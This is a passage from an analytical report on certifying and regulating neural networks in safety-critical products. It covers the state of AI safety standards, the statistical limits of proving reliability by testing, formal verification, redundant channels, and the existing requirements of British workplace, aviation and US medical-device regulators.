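His point about feedback is stronger. The report's main diagram of an AI system runs from data through learning to output, and the committee acknowledges in a note that the diagram omits feedback loops for systems that change the situation around them. The scheme also has no level for a flight controller that keeps learning in flight, because only Level D allows such learning and a flight controller affects safety.

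Ladkin is therefore right that TR 5469 does not deal adequately with adaptive control. This is a good reason not to base a rule for adaptive aircraft on it, but a weak reason to postpone rules for networks whose weights stay fixed in use. Most of the products in the audits and crash investigations do not need to learn while in use. Kurd and Kelly accepted in 2003 that a safety-critical network might have to stop learning after installation.

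### The texts that contain requirements

Several committees have been writing standards that a company could claim to meet. By early December 2026, only the standard for road vehicles had been published.

| Text | Field | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Functional safety in general | Draft, with comments on Part 3 closed in April 2026 |
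| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

ISO (2024) issued the vehicle text as a publicly available specification, which it can publish faster and with less agreement than a full international standard. The text has a clause on requirements for conformity and explains how to apply ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, to AI. Carmakers can also use ISO 21448, which, unlike IEC 61508, covers dangers caused by limits in a system's performance.

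The claim that there is no text to enforce is therefore false for cars. A critic could still say that the specification is too new, because engineers have had only about two years to use it and its publication does not prove that cars built to it have fewer accidents. That objection is about whether the requirements work, which regulators could start to find out by examining the first projects that used them.

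TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, would apply across many industries. It began as a single document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, whose last recorded stage dates from May 2024. Work then continued in separate parts. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, Part 1 contains the requirements, and developers are to use it with existing functional safety standards. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples. Comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, and it has not yet been published.

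This delay affects more than one industry. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a US expert committee, predicts that TS 22440 will become a foundation for later versions of IEC 61508 and for later standards on cars, machinery and industrial processes. The study also lists the railway software standard EN 50128 among those for which machine-learning safeguards are being developed. EN 50716 replaced that standard in 2023, so requirements for neural networks on railways now depend on an amendment to the new standard.

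The aviation text has two numbers because EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing it together. Their committee began in 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that existing aviation standards depend on the same tracing from requirements to code as IEC 61508, so a trained network fits them badly too.

The first edition deals with this by limiting its scope. It applies to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It leaves information security and human factors to other documents. It also excludes the highest-risk components. Aviation engineers use a hazard assessment to give each component a development assurance level, from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, to E, for failures with no effect on safety. The draft can be used only up to Level C, which covers major failures such as a significant increase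 in the crew's workload.

The networks whose failure could most directly kill people are therefore outside the first edition. They are still subject to control, because an aircraft needs approval before it enters service. A maker that wants to use a network at Level A would have to persuade the authority by some other method, so the lack of a standard can hold back the product. On the road, it held back the regulator instead. Uber could test its cars in Arizona without showing anyone that its software met a safety standard.

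Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025, EUROCAE aimed to publish it by the end of that year. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved it to the third quarter. The current project page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the text as a draft and gives a date of 31 December 2026. Reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, should follow in mid-2027.

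The committee had to resolve about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and many more from a public consultation by EUROCAE. A large number of comments does not necessarily mean deep disagreement, since reviewers also correct wording and ask for examples. After working through its consultation comments, EUROCAE reported strong agreement on the technical content, but the date has slipped again since then.

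Outside the committee, there is still doubt about certification. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describes uses that the industry wants, such as perception in poor visibility and predicting good flight paths. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US transport department's library, reports great potential in such systems but also uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence. This uncertainty supports the aviation committee's decision to start below the highest levels of risk.

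### Proof before broad use

The National Academies committee agreed with much of the case against the existing texts. It found that governments had made meaningful progress on guidance for AI, but that guidance alone could not meet the strict demands of safety-critical systems. It called for new standards, regulations and testing methods. It also wanted general AI standards to be compatible with each industry's own, so that makers do not face conflicting demands.

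Yet the committee did not conclude that regulators should wait. It wanted to move from investigating safety after accidents to a system in which manufacturers show that a product is safe enough before it is widely used. It compared this with research on human subjects, where scientists submit their plans to a review board before an experiment and return for further reviews as the work changes.

The two positions are compatible if the maker bears the burden of proof. A maker can hardly prove that a product is safe if the methods of proof are inadequate, so a product with too little evidence stays in limited use while the maker collects more. A gap in the standards is then a reason to delay the product's release rather than to go without a rule. The drawback is that some useful products will reach the public later, including some that would have turned out to be safe.

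The committee also questioned how medical software that advises a doctor is usually treated. Such products are common because the doctor remains responsible for the patient. The committee thought this differed from the normal approach to safety-critical systems, in which the maker demonstrates compliance before use and does not rely on a person to step in. The investigations of Uber and Tesla give this view some support, since both companies relied on drivers who had stopped watching.

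For self-driving cars, the committee proposed something like a driving test, in which a car would show a set of skills in varied light and weather. Experts would keep changing the scenarios so that companies could not design a car just to pass them. No test track can reproduce every condition, so simulation would have to cover the rest, and track tests would check that the simulated sensors behave like real ones.

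It also recommended regulation requiring makers to report to an independent body crashes and near misses in which a system had misinterpreted its surroundings. The body would regularly publish its analysis. This part of the proposal does not have to wait for TS 22440 or ED-324.

### Does unfinished mean unenforceable?

Aviation has enforced unfinished standards, although the argument for waiting assumes that a standard must be finished first. Its guidance on designing airborne electronic hardware, ED-80/DO-254, dates from 2000. After more than two decades of widespread use, authorities and companies identified parts that needed clarification and technologies that nobody had foreseen in 2000. EUROCAE expects the revision in 2028, and until then the industry continues to use the old text with its known gaps.

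A document also doesn't need strict language to have force. The established aviation software standard, DO-178C, has the modest title *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. It has influence because authorities accept it as a means of compliance, a recognised way to show that a product meets the law. EUROCAE and SAE want the same status for ED-324.

Even informative texts may have legal consequences. Ladkin observes that courts and other outside organisations treat IEC documents, whether normative or informative, as evidence of how the profession sees its current practice. If so, a maker that ignored every data check in TR 5469 could find it hard to defend itself after an accident. Ladkin cites no judgments, so this is an expert's observation rather than a documented pattern. India has also made the distinction between normative and informative texts less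 clear by adopting TR 5469 as an Indian Standard, although the text still contains no requirements.

Courts are a poor substitute for a clear rule because they act after someone has been hurt, and a maker cannot know in advance which parts of an informative text a judge will consider essential. If courts may use TR 5469 anyway, regulators have a reason to state beforehand which of its steps they expect.

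Another argument for acting early is that standards bodies may not finish until the law sets a date. The ED-324 committee has worked for seven years and repeatedly missed its targets, which is consistent with this argument. But the difficulty of the subject could also explain the delays, and nobody can know how fast the committee would have worked under a legal deadline.

There is better evidence that legislation can start technical work. EASA (2026) describes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation that it proposed in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal refers to the draft of ED-324, so the regulator was building on that text before it was finished. But a legal deadline does not guarantee that the work will finish on time, as the delay to the European harmonised standards for AI shows.

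Legislators can require the maker to show that a network is acceptably safe for its stated use, and leave the maker to justify the method. Britain's general duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable already works this way. Such a rule can take effect before the standards are complete, and no draft has to be copied into law. But without an agreed text, more depends on the judgement of the assessor who accepts or rejects the maker's evidence.

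## Can an assessor tell whether a network is safe enough?

An assessor can show by testing that a network fails less than once in 1,000 demands, but not that it fails less than once in a billion hours. The limit is statistical, so neither a better standard nor a more skilled assessor can remove it.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a network fails with probability p each time it has to act, and that the trials are independent of each other. The chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the assessor finds the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

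(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that the failure probability is no higher than about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies this calculation to the limits for functions that act on demand.

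| Level | Failure probability must be below | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

A maker can often run this many tests, especially in simulation. Functions that run continuously are harder to test because their limits are set in failures per hour. To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours, a system has to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing.

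Many of SMIRK's 208,884 verification images are near-duplicates, so counting each one as a trial overstates n. The number of separate encounters with a pedestrian would be a fairer value, and it is much smaller.

### How the evidence weakens

One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. After 3,000 trials with one failure, the assessor can claim only that the rate is below about one in 630, and would need roughly 1,750 more trials without a failure to return to one in 1,000.

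Developers will usually want to correct the fault, which requires far more evidence. Retraining can change every weight, so the earlier trials tested a different function. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought that a bad fix could reduce reliability by any amount and that only a long run without failures could restore confidence. A cautious assessor would therefore count trials from zero again after retraining.

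An unrepresentative test does more damage because the assessor can't detect the problem from the results. Suppose a network passes 3,000 trials in daylight, but 5% of its real use is at night, when it fails one time in ten. Its failure rate in service is then at least 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 200, which is five times the bound the assessor calculated.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in future use must be identical to the mix in the test, and that the tester must detect every failure. They describe a program whose developer had assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. For a network, wrong labels can also hide failures, since a missed pedestrian counts as a correct answer if the label says nobody was there. No test of a vision system can match future roads exactly,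 so the bound from such a test always depends on an argument that the difference is small enough.

### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini explain why some limits are as low as one in a billion. Civil aviation applies this limit, per flying hour, to catastrophic failures. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years flies roughly 100 million hours, so the limit still leaves a chance of about one in ten that a given critical system causes such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Those hours would supply only about a thirtieth of the evidence needed to confirm the limit.

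Testing many copies of a system at once does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would take more than a million years on average to fail once, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. They found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, a single copy would fail after 16 days of testing on average. Flight control and driving systems do not qualify, because they process new inputs many times a second.

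Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one set of data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, leaving those that almost never cause a failure.

They also put the problem in a form that does not depend on confidence levels. An observer with no prior opinion watches a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours is

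t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of running for the same length of time again without failure is therefore one half. Anyone who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe that many, or have strong reasons for confidence before the test begins.

Computers have become much faster since then, and engineers can now simulate very large numbers of tests. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted this but argued that the doubt is then about whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are correct. For example, SMIRK's simulated world had no dogs or plastic bags, so even a billion hours of simulation would not have tested how the system responds to them. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, since what an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence.

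### Counting miles

The same formula applies to self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, took the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their target. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

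Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and quoted Paddock's view that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions. With no deaths in 10 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, almost 28 times the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so by the same formula about four million miles without an injury would suggest a lower injury rate than human drivers have. But a car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing that test, so a car must be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing.

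A large fleet can cover 275 million miles quickly once it is on sale, but then the public shares the risk of the test. An assessor can also consider more than the car's mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, calls it more realistic to ask how much the miles driven add to the confidence that the maker's precautions already justify, but finds that strong claims are still hard to prove.

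### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification avoids sampling altogether. A verifier takes a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs S, and tries to prove that

f(x; w) is in S for every x in X.

The set X can contain infinitely many inputs, so a successful proof covers cases that no test could exhaust.

One family of methods calculates upper and lower limits for each node and passes them from layer to layer. This is fast, but the limits can become too wide. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two hidden nodes both copy it, and the output subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0. A simple interval calculation treats the two copies as independent, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. If the safe range is narrower than that, the verifier can only return "unknown".

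Exact methods translate the network into equations and logical conditions, then search for an input that breaks the rule. They either find one or prove that none exists. The search grows quickly with the number of nodes, because a common type of node can be on or off, so k such nodes have up to 2ᵏ combinations.

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues tried this in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), using networks that suggest lane changes on a motorway. The networks had 84 inputs, including the car's own speed and the positions of its neighbours. The rule was that a network must never suggest moving quickly to the left when another vehicle is there. The solver took 5.4 seconds to find the highest sideways speed for a network with four layers of ten nodes, and 3.7 hours for one with four layers of 50. With 60 nodes per layer, it ran out of time looking for the maximum, but proved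 in about three hours that the speed could never exceed 3 metres per second. SMIRK's detector has hundreds of times as many parameters as that network.

Methods have improved since 2017, but network size is still a problem. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. Most dealt with small or medium-sized networks, and many used small benchmarks without validation in real conditions. Only seven explicitly discussed their own limitations.

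The studies also show that useful proofs can cover more than small changes to an image. One team divided the possible situations in a vertical collision between aircraft into small cubes and checked whether the network's commands were safe throughout each cube. Another checked that an avionics network's output always moved in the required direction when an input changed. A third calculated the largest possible difference between a network and the compressed version meant for a small onboard computer, which addresses EASA's concern about altering a network after testing it. All these properties can be stated precisely. For collision avoidance, the inputs are physical quantities such as height and speed, so the property being checked can describe the hazard itself.

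Nobody has an equally precise description of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Verifiers of vision networks therefore often prove the easier property that a network's answer stays the same if no pixel of a particular image changes by more than a small amount ε. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original image, the proof guarantees that it also misses them in the altered versions. The proof also covers only images close to the original, so a proof for an image of someone standing does not cover a person lying on the road, a case SMIRK's requirements leave out. A team that forgot this hazard would not write a property for it, so even a powerful verifier would not check it.

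Faster tools may remove the size limit, but they cannot supply a missing requirement. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same difficulty about ordinary programs, where a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings rather than to the real world.

### Equal scores, different networks

A test score does not determine which function a network has learned, a problem researchers call underspecification. Many sets of weights can give the same score but behave differently on inputs that the test includes rarely or not at all.

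Suppose two pedestrian detectors are tested on 10,000 images, 50 of which show wheelchair users, and each makes 100 errors. The first detects all 50 wheelchair users, while the second misses them all. Both are 99% accurate, so a developer who compares only their scores has no reason to prefer the first, which is safer. A buyer who uses the second near a hospital, where wheelchair users are more common, will see a failure rate much higher than 1%.

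Cheng and colleagues found a related effect in their motorway networks. They trained several on the same data, and to their surprise not all of them satisfied the safety rule. With a vehicle on the left, the highest leftward speed that a network could output ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second. Approving the training data would therefore not have been enough to approve every network trained on them. The result does not clearly demonstrate underspecification, because the networks also differed in size and the paper does not compare their accuracy.

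Assessors can reduce the problem by testing important groups separately, as SMIRK's verifiers did, but small groups give weak evidence. Even the detector that found all 50 wheelchair users could still miss up to about 6% of wheelchair users (3/50 = 0.06). The assessor also has to examine the exact network that will go into the product. Good results from an earlier version, or from another network built by the same method, are weaker evidence than a test of one machine part is for an identical part.

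### Adding a second channel

Engineers can ask less of a network by adding a monitor or a second channel that acts when the network fails. If the system fails only when both channels fail, its failure probability is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B fails when A fails).

Suppose two channels, A and B, each fail on 1% of demands, and the system fails only when both do. If their failures are independent, the system fails on 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or one in 10,000. If B instead fails on 30% of the demands on which A fails, the system fails on 0.3% of demands, 30 times as often. If both always fail together, the second channel adds no protection.

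Errors can coincide even when the channels have nothing in common except the task. Suppose 10% of scenes are foggy, and each channel fails on 10% of foggy scenes and never in clear weather. Each then has an overall error rate of 1%. Even if their errors within the fog are independent, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000 scenes, which is ten times the one in 10,000 found by multiplying their overall error rates. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone, which is the reason Littlewood and Strigini give for doubting that programs fail independently.

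In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption by running 27 versions of a conventional program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks trained on overlapping data, or fed by the same camera, seem at least as likely to share weaknesses.

A long test may not reveal that versions of a program fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would predict about one joint failure in ten billion hours, which is too low by a factor of about a thousand. In Britain, a study group on nuclear safety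 concluded in Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield's *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (1998) that claims of extremely high reliability are "not believable" if they rest on complete independence between programs.

A safer way to use two channels requires no assumption that they fail independently, because both cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails alone. If a simple conventional channel fails on at most one demand in 10,000, the pair meets that limit however bad the network is, provided that the network cannot block or disable the simple channel. Uber's test car in Tempe did not meet this condition, because it switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

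*Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, by Burns and Littlewood, builds on another design that avoids estimating the dependence between channels. One channel is simple enough that it may contain no faults. If the complex channel fails once in 100 demands and the assessor sees a 10% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. This calculation assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The weak point is the 10%, which is a judgement about a design and hard to measure.

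An assessor also has to repeat the calculation for each dangerous kind of error, because combining two channels can reduce one kind while increasing another. If either channel can apply the brakes, the system misses fewer pedestrians, but the false alarms from both channels add up. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses, as happened when SMIRK's developers added their detector.

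### Is a required process worth having?

If tests and proofs cannot establish that some products are safe, a regulator could require a careful process instead. *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* (2007), a study by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, warned against treating the process as proof. The committee wanted developers to support explicit claims about a product with evidence that others could examine. It considered a rigorous process essential to preserve that evidence, but not evidence of dependability in itself.

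The National Research Council committee's reason was that the link between process and product is too weak in software. A factory makes thousands of identical parts, so inspectors can learn something about the rest from a sample. Software teams rarely build the same thing twice, and even the best organisation can produce a seriously flawed program. Some certification schemes imply that following the steps for the highest integrity level keeps failures below one per billion hours. The committee said such claims "have no scientific basis".

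Littlewood and Strigini quantify the weakness. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. Few methods for building neural networks have even ten products with a confirmed record of very high reliability.

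This is a good argument against approving a network just because its developers followed every step, but it does little to show that the steps shouldn't be required. The 3/n bound is valid only if the developers never trained on the test data, the test cases came from the operating domain, and the tested weights are the ones in the product. An assessor cannot establish any of this by looking at the finished network, and so needs records of the development process to use the product evidence.

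Process rules also work better for rejecting products than for approving them. Leaked test data or an untested retrained version is enough reason to refuse a network, but a network without these faults may still be unsafe. The National Research Council committee thought much of the benefit of aviation's software standard might come from the safety culture it encourages, though the committee had little data on which methods reduce failures.

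A certificate for following a process can give false confidence. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 2011 against schemes based on compliance alone, because such schemes offer little incentive to learn whether the practices work. One safeguard is to cap the reliability that anyone may claim. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not let a safety analysis assume that critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to achieve it with separate protection.

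A stricter answer is that whatever an assessor cannot check should not perform the safety function. The National Research Council committee took a similar view when it recommended that one small component, or at most a few, should guarantee each critical property. A network could then make a warehouse robot efficient, while a simple independent device stops the robot when someone enters its path. This is the best answer where such a device exists. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* also examines run-time assurance, which limits the effect of a network's errors during flight.

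But no simple device can read a mammogram or recognise every pedestrian in time. For these tasks, the strict rule would exclude a network even when it is safer than the available alternative. Littlewood and Strigini noted that surgeons make enough mistakes for a moderately dependable robot to reduce the risk in some operations. If people fail at a task once in 50 attempts, 300 representative, independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that a network fails less than half as often. An assessor can check that claim, and a regulator can require the maker to state it and the number of independent trials behind it.

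## What do sector regulators already require?

Regulators in every sector covered here already enforce safety duties that apply to neural networks. Most are general and do not mention networks. The sectors differ most in whether anyone has to check a network before people depend on it.

### British workplaces

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets goals and leaves the method to each company. Employers must protect their workers and anyone else their work affects. Companies that design, make or supply equipment for use at work have similar duties. HSE considers that, because the Act is written this way, it applies to any technology and covers AI without amendment. A company that uses AI where it affects safety must assess the risk and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. The assessment should include cyber security.

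The leading case on "reasonably practicable" is *Edwards v. National Coal Board* from 1949, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. An owner must therefore still take a measure whose burden is somewhat greater than its benefits.

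Inspectors of hazardous installations have a rough way to put numbers on this. HSE's *HID’s approach to ‘as low as reasonably practicable’ (ALARP) decisions* defines a proportion factor:

proportion factor = (cost of the measure ÷ deaths it prevents) ÷ value of preventing one death.

The guidance sets that value at about £1 million. Where the risk is already close to broadly acceptable, a company can refuse a measure only if the factor exceeds 1, or possibly 2. At the edge of what is tolerable, the threshold is at least 10.

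Suppose a second sensor for a site vehicle's pedestrian detector would cost £300,000 over its life and prevent an expected 0.1 deaths. That is £3 million per death prevented, a factor of 3. The company would have to fit the sensor if its workers faced a risk near the tolerable limit, but might not have to if the risk was already very low. In either case, it could not argue that it can't afford the sensor, because HSE doesn't consider the size or finances of the business.

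The 0.1 is difficult to estimate because it depends on how often the network fails. The guidance favours safety when there is such doubt. If the uncertainty is large, or the worst case could kill many people, inspectors expect companies to adopt any measure that looks reasonable at first sight. Not knowing a network's failure rate is therefore a reason to add safeguards.

### How a practice becomes "good practice"

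Companies can usually avoid this calculation by following good practice, which inspectors treat as the minimum. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged and recognised as satisfying the law when a company applies them properly to a relevant case. This is narrower than the way engineers use the term, since agreement among engineers is not enough. "Best practice" usually means something above the legal minimum.

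Approved Codes of Practice have the strongest status. If a prosecutor proves that a company ignored a relevant part of one, the court will find the company at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in another way. HSE also recognises its own guidance, and it may recognise standards from bodies such as ISO and IEC, guidance from other government departments, trade federations or professional institutions, and unwritten practice that an industry has firmly established. But a practice that everyone in an industry follows does not qualify automatically, since the whole industry may be doing too little.

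Before recognising a practice, HSE must be satisfied that the practice takes account of the risks, the costs and what is technically feasible. The practice should rely as far as possible on removing hazards and on physical engineering controls, and as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. It must also define where it applies and be specific enough to follow.

Some documents on neural networks come from eligible bodies, including ISO and IEC, which published TR 5469, and the IET, a professional institution. AMLAS comes from a university, so it would probably need the backing of an industry or standards body. TR 5469 might not meet the last condition, because it leaves so many decisions to the developer. The preference for engineering controls would also count against any practice that relies mainly on a person watching the network, as Uber did in Tempe.

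In its public account of its approach to AI, HSE does not name any neural-network practice that it recognises as good practice. It describes benchmarks for AI as still developing, is helping to write them, and plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27. Established good practice for machine guards and emergency stops still applies to the equipment around a network. But steps specific to networks, such as keeping test data separate, do not seem to have the standing to be a legal minimum.

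Where no good practice establishes the necessary controls, HSE still expects a company that uses a network to evaluate the risk explicitly. A company that relies on a network to keep people away from a machine therefore has more to demonstrate, in principle, than a company that fits a standard guard, but the inspector has less to compare its answer with.

### What an inspector can do

In most British workplaces, nobody has to approve a neural network before a company switches it on. Inspectors may find it on a visit or after an accident. They can serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for fixing a problem, or a prohibition notice, which stops a dangerous activity. A court can impose an unlimited fine on a company and send individuals to prison for up to two years.

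Inspectors can act without understanding a neural network's weights. According to HSE's *Drafting notices*, the existence of a risk should be enough to uphold a notice when the facts call for improvement but it is hard to tell which reasonably practicable step a company has missed. In a prosecution, the Act makes the defendant prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Both rules help with neural networks because their faults are difficult to locate.

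Oil platforms and large chemical plants are exceptions, because they do face prior checks. Their operators must submit a safety case or safety report, and HSE can reject a safety case, ask for a different design or stop further work. A network with a safety role at one of these sites should therefore be examined in advance.

New installations have to meet current good practice, while operators of older ones must upgrade only so far as is reasonably practicable. If HSE recognised a practice for neural networks, developers of new systems would have to follow it or match its level of protection. A company with a network already in service could argue against retraining and retesting it, but would have to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

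HSE also plans to consult on changes to the regulations that require employers to report injuries and dangerous occurrences. Unless those reports record whether AI was involved, it will be hard to count the accidents in Britain to which a neural network contributed.

### Aviation

In aviation, the maker needs approval before the product enters service. European and American regulators both apply this principle to neural networks. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency started with standards, while the US Federal Aviation Administration started with applications.

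EASA published guidance before approving any product. While it prepares binding rules, it handles early applications through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules do not cover. EASA initially sets the same limits as the draft standard ED-324 on how a network may learn and how critical it may be. It does not relax its requirements for a network that is only a small part of a larger system.

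Applicants have to show that their data suit the operating domain and that a trained network still behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. They must record data that accident investigators can use. Engineers and pilots both need explanations of the network's output, though of different kinds. EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may do on new data than on the data it learned from. In its usual form, the maker claims that

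P(error on new data ≤ error on training data + ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the network has a 2% error rate in training, with ε at one percentage point and δ at 5%, the maker is claiming with 95% confidence that the error rate on new data will not exceed 3%. The claim holds only if the new data come from the same operating domain. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention an EASA research project that looked for practical ways to establish such bounds, which suggests that the requirement existed before there were practical methods for meeting it.

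Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun would probably come first, followed by traffic detection.

EASA is still preparing the binding rules. Its proposal of November 2025 covers AI that assists people or works with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general requirements to individual parts of aviation.

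In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations where the human user is remote or absent. EASA takes a stricter position on supervision than Uber and Tesla did. In September, it told a conference of aviation authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system.

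The FAA says its roadmap brings AI into the existing system of aviation safety requirements. Yet *Technical Discipline*, an FAA page on machine learning, states that assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. The FAA reconciles the two through issue papers, in which it and an applicant agree on how an unusual design will meet existing law.

The equipment maker Collins Aerospace used this route for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network replaces a calculation that needs more computing power, and the pilot decides whether to take the advice. Collins and the FAA chose a function at Level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any effect on safety. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process, along with test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which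 the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper.

This shows that a regulator can agree on specific evidence for a neural network before the standard is finished. We can infer little from it about a network that flies the aircraft. Cofer works for Collins, so the favourable account of the process comes partly from the applicant.

The FAA and EASA also differ over what to examine. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries that ED-324 concentrates on how a team develops a network and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the following properties and supply evidence for each:

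- how closely the output agrees with the expected output
- what the network does inside and outside its operating domain
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its output
- how much a small change in the input alters the output
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The FAA's concern resembles the National Research Council's warning against treating process as proof, but the last item on the FAA's list still calls for records of the data. EASA also requires performance tests on independent data. Because the two regulators disagree, makers may have to prepare two sets of evidence for one product. Bezzecchi and two colleagues warn that this could make some useful systems uneconomic. All three work for manufacturers, but the cost of duplicated work is still real.

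A maker that fails to persuade the authority cannot put the system on a certified aircraft. If a danger appears later, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, change or stop using the equipment.

### Medical devices

American law requires FDA review before most AI medical devices go on sale, but some software needs none. In 2016, Congress excluded certain programs that support a doctor's decision, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the recommendation. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify. In January 2026, the FDA also relaxed its guidance, saying it does not intend to enforce device rules against some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation.

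The FDA also enforces rules on the development process. Since February 2026, its quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical devices. Makers must plan the design, check it against its requirements, validate it for its intended use and control changes. These duties apply even to the lowest-risk devices if they run on software. An inspector can ask how a maker validated a neural network, and the FDA can act if the maker has no adequate answer, although the regulation does not mention training data or distribution shift.

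Updates are harder to fit into a system of prior review. Under the ordinary American rules, a maker that significantly changes a cleared device has to submit it for review again. This discourages unsafe changes but can delay corrections. The National Academies committee expected machine learning to require broader rules on changes after release.

In 2022, Congress gave makers another option, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the data and tests it will use for each, and the risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

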